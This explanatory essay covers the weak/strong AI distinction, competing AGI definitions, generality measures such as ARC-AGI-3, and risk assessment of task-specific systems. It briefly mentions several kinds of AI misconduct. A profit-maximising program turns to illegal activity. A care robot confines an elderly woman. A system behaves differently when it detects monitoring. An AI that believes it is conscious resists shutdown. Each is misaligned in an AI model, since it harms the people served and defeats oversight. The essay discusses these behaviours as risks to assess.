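# Weak and Strong AI: How Task-Specific and General Systems Differ, and What the Difference Means for Risk Assessment

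## What weak and strong AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. In business usage, a weak or "narrow" AI system does one task or a bounded set of tasks, such as driving a car or answering a bank's customers. A strong system could do almost any intellectual task, including tasks its builders never had in mind. Philosophers use the same terms differently, to discuss whether a computer could have a mind. Writers on AI have mixed the two usages for decades. This makes it harder to judge how dangerous a system is, because there is plenty of evidence about what machines can do but very little about whether they feel anything.

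### Allianz's definitions

Both usages appear in a report on AI risk that the large German insurer Allianz published in March 2018. In the press release, Allianz (2018) told businesses that weak AI could perform specific tasks, while future strong AI would solve difficult problems and "execute complex transactions". Allianz did not define that last phrase, but its press release lists processing financial transfers among the things AI already did, so moving money cannot be enough to make a transaction complex. A workable definition is a dealing with other parties that has many dependent steps, needs judgement, and moves money or rights in ways that are hard to reverse. Under this definition, buying a company is a complex transaction, but paying the monthly rent by standing order is not.

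The full report, Allianz's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. The car's software makes difficult decisions in traffic, yet the same "artificial brain" could not pick stocks or play chess "without an increase in computing power". But extra computing power alone would not enable the software to play chess, because it relies on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Allianz gives a better explanation a few lines later, when it links the abilities of existing AI to the amount of data it has learned from. People, by contrast, can learn a new concept without necessarily seeing examples, by connecting it to more abstract ideas they already hold. Allianz says strong AI would share this ability to generalise and would solve problems it had never seen before. Everything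 then on the market counted as weak AI, including customer-service chatbots, product recommenders and programs for medical diagnosis.

So far the distinction is about range of ability. But a box on the same page defines strong AI as either "a machine with consciousness, sentience and mind" or artificial general intelligence approaching human cognitive abilities, as though the two were interchangeable. The main text then adds that strong systems are "not necessarily as conscious as humans". Michael Bruch, Allianz's head of emerging trends, also mixed the two ideas in an interview with the trade outlet Insurance Business. He said that some people equate strong AI with general intelligence, and in the same sentence described it as the stage at which machines gain conscious experience. A risk manager following this guidance would not know whether to watch for a machine that can do many jobs or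 one that is conscious.

### Searle and the Chinese room

The association of these terms with minds goes back to the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, for instance by making hypotheses precise enough to test. He used "strong AI" for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Both terms described opinions about computers, not kinds of product. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he disputed the claim that programs such as those of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, understood the stories.

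Searle asks the reader to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The man follows the rules to match the symbols he receives with symbols to hand out, recognising them only by their shapes. With practice he becomes so good at this that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook, scratch paper) does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand a word. Searle thought that anyone who insists that some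 subsystem inside the man understands Chinese is assuming the point in dispute.

Philosophers still disagree about who won this exchange. The important point for risk assessment is that Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument doesn't limit what a program can do. On his view, a program that negotiated contracts flawlessly in forty languages would understand none of them, but the contracts would still bind the parties. So his "weak AI" doesn't mean narrow AI, and refuting his "strong AI" would give no reassurance about a system with broad abilities.

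### From strong AI to AGI

By the early 2000s, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" to mean something close to broad, human-level ability, and "narrow AI" to mean its opposite. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and his fellow editor Cassio Pennachin did not want to use "strong AI" for a book they were preparing around 2002. The natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built existing systems, and one of those systems, IBM's Deep Blue, played chess very well. Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning. The book's provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates it to 2007.

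None of them knew that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, had already used the term in a paper on future arms races. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) gives the earliest known definition of AGI, as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that these systems "do not have to be 'conscious'". He cared that they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

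Later writers have been less careful, though one survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), keeps the terms apart, using "strong AI" only for machines with real mental states and "AGI" for broad ability. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) as the same thing. One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a strong AI to be both entirely autonomous and conscious. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who say "AGI" now either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

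The terms "task-specific AI" and "general AI" avoid much of the confusion around "weak" and "strong" AI. Task-specific AI is a system that developers build and test for one task or a limited set of tasks. General AI can take on a wide, open-ended range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not built for. Calling a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a larger claim, that it matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, so a statement about it means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using.

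### Where consciousness matters and where it does not

Gubrud was right to set consciousness aside, and two of Allianz's own examples help show why. In one, developers build a portfolio-management program to maximise profit within a set category of risk. It works when they test it on a few assets they picked themselves, but in the real world it discovers that illegal activities are more profitable. In the other, a care robot has the goal of maximising the well-being of an elderly woman with Parkinson's disease. To prevent falls, it starts controlling when she can leave her apartment, and she becomes depressed. Whether the machine has feelings makes no difference in either example. The harm depends on the goal the developers set, how many ways of reaching it the machine can find, and what it has the power to do.

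VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats consciousness and intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as separate axes. If someone made an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities, VanRullen writes, the result would be "a conscious dumb AI", no more able to wipe out humanity than before. He also cites a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an expert reads a program's code and finds that it will destroy humanity. Learning that the code also produces consciousness would not change the expert's prediction. Rieck, in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, likewise concludes that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the point to testing, since a system without consciousness could still detect when people are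 monitoring it and behave differently when they are not.

VanRullen allows that a conscious AI might feel empathy and so treat people better. Very high intelligence might also require the computations behind consciousness, in which case the most capable machines would all be conscious. In both cases, an assessor would still learn more from testing what the system can do and what it does than from a theory of consciousness.

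Hoel (2026) raises a harder objection in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. An AI that believes it is conscious may decide that its own interests count, and so find moral reasons to resist shutdown or even to rank its welfare above humanity's. Hoel therefore wants developers to design systems to which no serious theory of consciousness could apply, and to let those systems know it. This is a reason to care what an AI believes about itself, but the belief can cause this harm whether or not it is true, and testers can look for it in the system's reasoning and behavior. Hoel also grants that deception and human misuse would remain problems even if machines were provably non-conscious.

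Consciousness matters a great deal to the separate question of what people might owe to an AI system. Hoel notes that it is widely seen as the most basic ground for moral patienthood, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Developers now retire old models, reset memories and put systems through hostile simulations, all of which would be hard to defend if the systems suffered. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, judge that the worst outcome would be a society that wrongly believes its AI is not conscious, and the second worst would be one that wrongly believes its AI is conscious.

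Nobody can currently settle whether AI is or will be conscious, so risk assessment can't wait for experts to agree. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that it would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel finds that some leading experts give near-term AI consciousness a substantial probability, while others, including Searle, think it is distant or impossible.

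### Breadth, performance and autonomy

Even when "strong" doesn't refer to having a mind, it conflates three properties that can vary separately. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does each one. Autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving the steps.

Musser distinguishes a system's breadth from its performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Developers train language models on the narrow-sounding task of predicting the next word in a text. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and users can then ask the model for almost anything. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also separates breadth from performance in its "Levels of AGI"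 scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the Go-playing program AlphaGo ranks as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on this scale.

The difference between weak and strong AI affects how to read test results. Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score and compare AI systems. A high score shows that a system does those tasks well, but it is weak evidence that the system can do a wide range of tasks unless the test tasks are varied and unlike the ones it trained on.

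DeepMind's scale grades autonomy as a third axis, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). A system's autonomy depends heavily on how people set it up. The same language model can draft an email for a person to check and send, or it can have the password to the email account. In the second case it is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. The term "agent" is also used loosely. Allianz called even its chatbots "agents", and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describing agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its rival Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

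A risk assessment needs to consider a system's autonomy separately from how general the system is. A self-driving car is narrow, as Allianz said, but it can kill someone because it acts at speed with nobody checking each decision. A broad language model that only answers questions may do less direct harm, although people can use its answers to do a lot of harm.

Popular definitions of AGI tend to combine autonomy, high performance and breadth. *AGI*, a short guide by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a very broad and very capable system could fail to qualify because people limited its autonomy. METR also notes a reported definition based on $100 billion in profits, which measures none of the three properties.

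Allianz's complex transaction requires all of them together. To buy a warehouse, for example, the buyer has to read the title documents, value the building, judge whether the seller is honest, negotiate the price, sign, and transfer the money. A program that only values buildings might price the warehouse perfectly but fail to detect that the seller does not own it. A language model that can handle every step might still misread a clause. A person signing at the end could catch either mistake, but if an agent signs, the money is transferred without that final check.

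## How generality is measured and how today's systems score

Generality is harder to measure than performance on a single task, because nobody can test a system on every possible task. Researchers therefore have to choose which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one and how to combine the results. They have made these choices in very different ways, so a system that looks general by one measure can look narrow by another.

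### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious measure takes in every task a computer could pose. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2007. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

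Here π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, which are worlds or games that a program could simulate and that give the agent rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. The formula multiplies each expected reward by its weight and adds up the results. A chess program scores low because it collects plenty of reward at chess but very little anywhere else.

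No one can compute this number. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so researchers can only sample from it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists one attempt, a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different speeds.

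The weights are also a problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so a different language gives a different ranking of agents. Because simpler environments get more weight, anything as complicated as a hospital or a property sale counts for very little.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, uses a more practical measure. It compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's written English with that of fluent, literate adults.

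| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that most older ideas of AGI fit the next level up, "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

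The scale gives assessors a vocabulary but not a test. Morris and colleagues did not specify a fixed list of tasks, so two assessors could place the same system at different levels by testing it on different tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns because breadth also comes in degrees. A Go program and a self-driving car's software both count as narrow, yet the driving software has to handle pedestrians, weather and road works, while the Go program handles only a board. They use five degrees of generality, from an agent that does a single task to one that covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. This is an improvement for risk assessment, since most commercial systems fall between those extremes.

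### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the missing list of tasks from psychology. It counts an AI as AGI if the AI has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and uses them at least as well. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and worked out which scores correlate. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts the abilities they found into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and narrow ones such as associative memory at the bottom.

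Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They divide each ability into narrower ones and test those with tasks like the ones psychologists give people. Many of the tasks are easy for an adult, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete or retelling the gist of a story. A system that passes every test scores 100%, which they count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

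| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

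The most striking results are the scores of zero for memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information. A buyer needs this ability to remember in week six what the seller promised in week one.

A total can hide a gap like this. Suppose one system scores 50 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while another scores 90 on five and 10 on the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is still 50 for the first system but only 30 for the second, because it gives more weight to low scores. The geometric mean suits a job that needs all ten abilities at once, but the arithmetic mean is fairer if a person can step in where the machine is weak. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5, which each have a zero, would come out equal despite the progress between them. The ten separate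 scores are more useful to an assessor than either average.

The equal weights and the use of human tests are also open to question. A person who can retell a story can usually recall a meeting as well, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short memory test. In a machine, the two abilities may not go together. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and they warn that their score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its 57% score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

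### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system might do well on all ten abilities only because its developers trained it on a lot of similar material. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that a test of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than the skills it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a human can learn, as efficiently as a human does.

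The foundation's first two benchmarks were puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The third, released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must discover what the keys do, which object they move and how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, everyday symbols and anything close to an existing game, so that knowledge from the internet would be of little use.

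For each level a system completes, its score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed on first seeing the level and a is the number the AI needed. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person keeps a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, while any amount of computing between moves is free. A cap limits the bonus for beating the human player. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so an AI that never finishes the last level can't get more than about 67%.

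The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. The figure means that some people could finish each game on first sight, but a typical person might not finish them all.

Much of *ARC-AGI-3*'s design is meant to stop systems from passing by practising on similar material. The foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on material very close to its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' numerical colour code in its reasoning although the testers had never mentioned it. The foundation therefore keeps 110 of the 135 games private and makes them harder than the public ones and different in kind.

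It also showed how much a hand-built harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices, can distort a score. On a variant of one public game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness whose builders had studied a few of the other games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first game was solved by the builders' ingenuity, which did not carry over to the second. On the private games, without such help, Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best of any model at launch.

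### Whether one ability lies behind all the scores

An assessor needs fewer tests if a system that does well on one test nearly always does well on others. Psychologists have found such a pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. A single statistical factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people's scores.

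Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For the 19 models with results on all five of his core tests (general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), one factor explained 90% of the variation. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor explained about 66%.

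These figures partly reflect how companies build models. Unlike human test-takers, language models are replaced by better ones every few months, and an old model does worse than a new one on nearly everything. This alone produces a strong common factor in their scores. Krakauer adds that the models learned from overlapping text and that companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

Krakauer then split the models by period. On a set of four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that the newer models are specialising, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at broad recall, but grants that the last group, with just four models, is too small to confirm this. Saturation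 could also be partly responsible for the drop, because once every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

Even a very strong common factor shows only that models which do better on one of the chosen tests tend to do better on the rest. It does not show that the models are general, because the factor would be the same if every model were equally bad at something the tests leave out, such as remembering last week's conversation.

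### General relative to what

Every measure so far depends on somebody's choice of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that the claim "this system is generally intelligent" has no meaning until the speaker names a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then writes generality as an average:

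$$G_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

A is the system, B is its budget of computing power, memory, time and tools, and Π is how well it does on a task τ. μ now stands for the mix of tasks, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks drawn from that mix. Legg and Hutter's formula has much the same form, with their preference for short programs serving as μ. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a mix of ten equally weighted parts, and the ARC Prize Foundation chose a collection of small games.

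Majumdar also defines a stricter version, which is the level the system reaches on nearly all tasks, for example on 90% of them. The system with ten scores of 50 again gets 50, but the one with five scores of 90 and five of 10 gets 10, which is the performance a customer would get on a task from its weaker half.

Majumdar proves from these definitions that a very small change in the mix of tasks can invalidate a claim that a system is general. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and only just does so. If one task in a hundred is replaced by a kind the system can't do, it fails the standard, even though the system hasn't changed. A company that moves a tested assistant from domestic invoices to foreign ones may change the mix in this way without noticing.

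Majumdar's other main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This also means that a system cannot reliably certify itself as one. Testing individual systems is still useful, however. Logicians have known since the 1950s that the same limit applies to almost every interesting question about what software does, and engineers still learn a lot by testing particular programs.

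### GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

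Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depends heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapter also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

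TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for discounting the higher figure. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and with its own reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also found that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

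The headline goes too far, though, because the adapter contains no hints about the games, unlike the hand-built harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. The adapter also helped the older model, Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and compressing history let Sol finish all six levels of a game on which no leading model had got past the first. But three times 7.8% is still far short of 99.9%, so most of the improvement has to come from the model. Someone comparing companies' models should use the standard figure, but the adapter figure is more relevant to a business that will run Astra through OpenAI's own service with its memory features switched on.

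With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes in a notation it invented as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The standard run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

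Other developers have since caught up. The foundation's leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, lists the following scores for models released between September and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
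| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with a provider adapter. The leaderboard does not give the set-up for each of the other models, so some of the gaps may come from the harness. Even so, all six models did well on the oldest puzzles, while their scores on the unfamiliar games covered almost the whole scale. A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought Inkling 2 Small nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.2.

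Astra's results elsewhere are uneven. According to OpenAI's figures, as collected by the AGI Society, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. These percentages do not form a profile like the one for GPT-5, because the tests differ in difficulty and 41% on a very hard test may be better than most people could do. They do show that a model can score nearly perfectly on a mathematics test and still fail more than half of a set of work tasks.

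The AGI Society also warns against counting the achievements of several systems as those of one. A company's systems may together cover an enormous range of tasks even if no single system does. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, so the proof itself doesn't count as Astra's achievement.

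### Whether AGI has already arrived

People who think AGI is here need not rely on Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, of Stanford University, argued in a 2023 essay that it had arrived because language models could already do things their developers had never trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way for a machine to do everything else. A person with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas sees no clear line between language and reasoning in a language model. Today's models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

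The origin of the term AGI supports this position. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a name for the opposite of narrow AI, and a chatbot that will attempt a poem, a tax question and a computer program is clearly not narrow. The position is also compatible with DeepMind's scale, on which the models of 2023 already ranked as general, though only at the lowest level. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well a general system must perform to be called AGI.

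Goertzel himself thinks today's systems don't yet have general intelligence. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to the way the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn and reason better despite having read far less than a person. ARC-AGI-3 scores can't settle Bach's objection, because the test counts moves in the game but not the computing behind each move or the years of human writing used to train the model.

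The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up a test that is easier to check. It lists ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. According to the AGI Society, Marcus referred to this list in his reply to Huang. Because the list predates the claim, neither side can adjust it to fit Astra. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

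*ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a reason to expect such gaps. It argues that reasoning models do well in fields they know broadly and where answers can be checked exactly during training, such as mathematics and programming. People, by contrast, can reason about subjects they know little about. Astra's strong mathematics and weaker office work fit this explanation, but its success at games nobody had described to it is evidence against the stronger claim that such models cannot cope with novelty. The foundation called that result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. It points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings. The games also do not test whether a model can deal with a seller who might be lying.

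A third group thinks the question can't be answered as it stands. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Johnson objects that wages, institutions and regulation decide which work is economically valuable. The company also uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

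Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by Aguilera Briones, examined the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten human abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of autumn 2026 have since weakened the conclusion about learning efficiency.

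Majumdar's argument leads to a more useful question for anyone deciding whether to rely on one of these systems, which is whether it is reliable enough for their own tasks. An insurer or a hospital can list the tasks it would give the system, how often each comes up and how serious a failure would be, and then test the system on those tasks with the same memory and tools it will have in use. Astra may be reliable enough for one company's tasks but not for another's.

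## Assessing the risk of a system built for one task

Engineers worked out how to assess the risks of aircraft, bridges and chemical plants long before AI. Their method suits task-specific AI because every step is easier when a system has only one job. They state what the system is for and the conditions in which it will work, list the ways it could cause harm, and estimate how often each will happen and how bad it will be. They then test the system on representative cases, set limits on its use and monitor it in service.

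### From intended use to monitoring

Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or reject claims for damaged household goods. The assessor starts with the model's intended use and its operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which developers design and test a system to work. The domain might be claims under €10,000, written in French or German, with at least one photograph. These limits rule out most of what could go wrong. For example, the assessor doesn't have to consider how the model would handle a claim for a sunken ship, because the insurer will never send it one.

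The list of hazards is also short. The model can only approve or reject claims, so it can err by approving an invalid claim or rejecting a valid one. The assessor looks for likely causes of these errors, such as a blurred photograph or a forged receipt, and asks who would bear the loss.

Next come frequency and severity. Suppose the model makes 200,000 decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Most errors cost almost nothing to put right, but 5% of them cost €4,000 each. The expected annual loss is

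$$200{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.05 \times €4{,}000 = €200{,}000$$

That is 1,000 errors a year, 50 of them costly. The insurer can now judge whether a safeguard is worth its price. A second check that halved the errors would save about €100,000 a year, so it would be worth buying at €30,000 but not at €150,000.

The insurer has to measure the error rate by testing the model on past claims with known correct outcomes that were kept out of the training data. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests work for task-specific systems. Developers train the model towards a clear objective, so evaluators know what to measure. The range of possible inputs is limited, so a sample can cover it. A second evaluator can reproduce the result by using the same cases and measure.

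The sample has to be large, though. If the model gets 5 of 1,000 test claims wrong, its error rate appears to be 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. (If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.) With 100 errors in 20,000 claims, the interval narrows to about 0.4–0.6%. The test claims must also resemble the real ones, because evaluators can learn little from a July sample about how the model handles burst-pipe claims in January.

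The results help the insurer set limits. If the model does badly on jewellery claims, a person can decide those instead. A cap on the amount it may approve limits the damage from a wrong payment, even if nobody knows how often wrong payments will occur. Once the model is in use, staff recheck a random sample of its decisions, because prices, customers and fraudsters' methods change. This monitoring is cheap because an experienced claims handler can usually tell whether a decision was wrong.

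### Correlated failure

The estimate of €200,000 is an average and does not show how much the loss varies from year to year. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong decision does not make another more likely, the total hardly varies. Nearly every year would have between 900 and 1,100 errors.

Suppose the insurer installs a faulty update that makes every decision wrong, and nobody notices for two days. The model handles about 548 claims a day, so it makes about 1,100 errors, more than in a normal year. If 5% of these are costly as well, the two days cost about €220,000. This is a correlated failure, in which one fault repeats across every copy of a system and every decision it makes. Human claims handlers also make mistakes, but they don't all start making the same mistake at the same time.

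If there is a one-in-ten chance of such an update each year, the expected annual loss rises by only about €22,000, but the loss in a bad year more than doubles. An assessor therefore has to estimate the worst plausible year as well as the average one. Trying the update on 5% of claims first would cut the 1,100 errors to about 55, whereas reducing the everyday error rate does nothing about a bad update. Rechecking ten random decisions a day would expose a model that got everything wrong, but on about 60% of days it would miss a fault that made one decision in twenty wrong.

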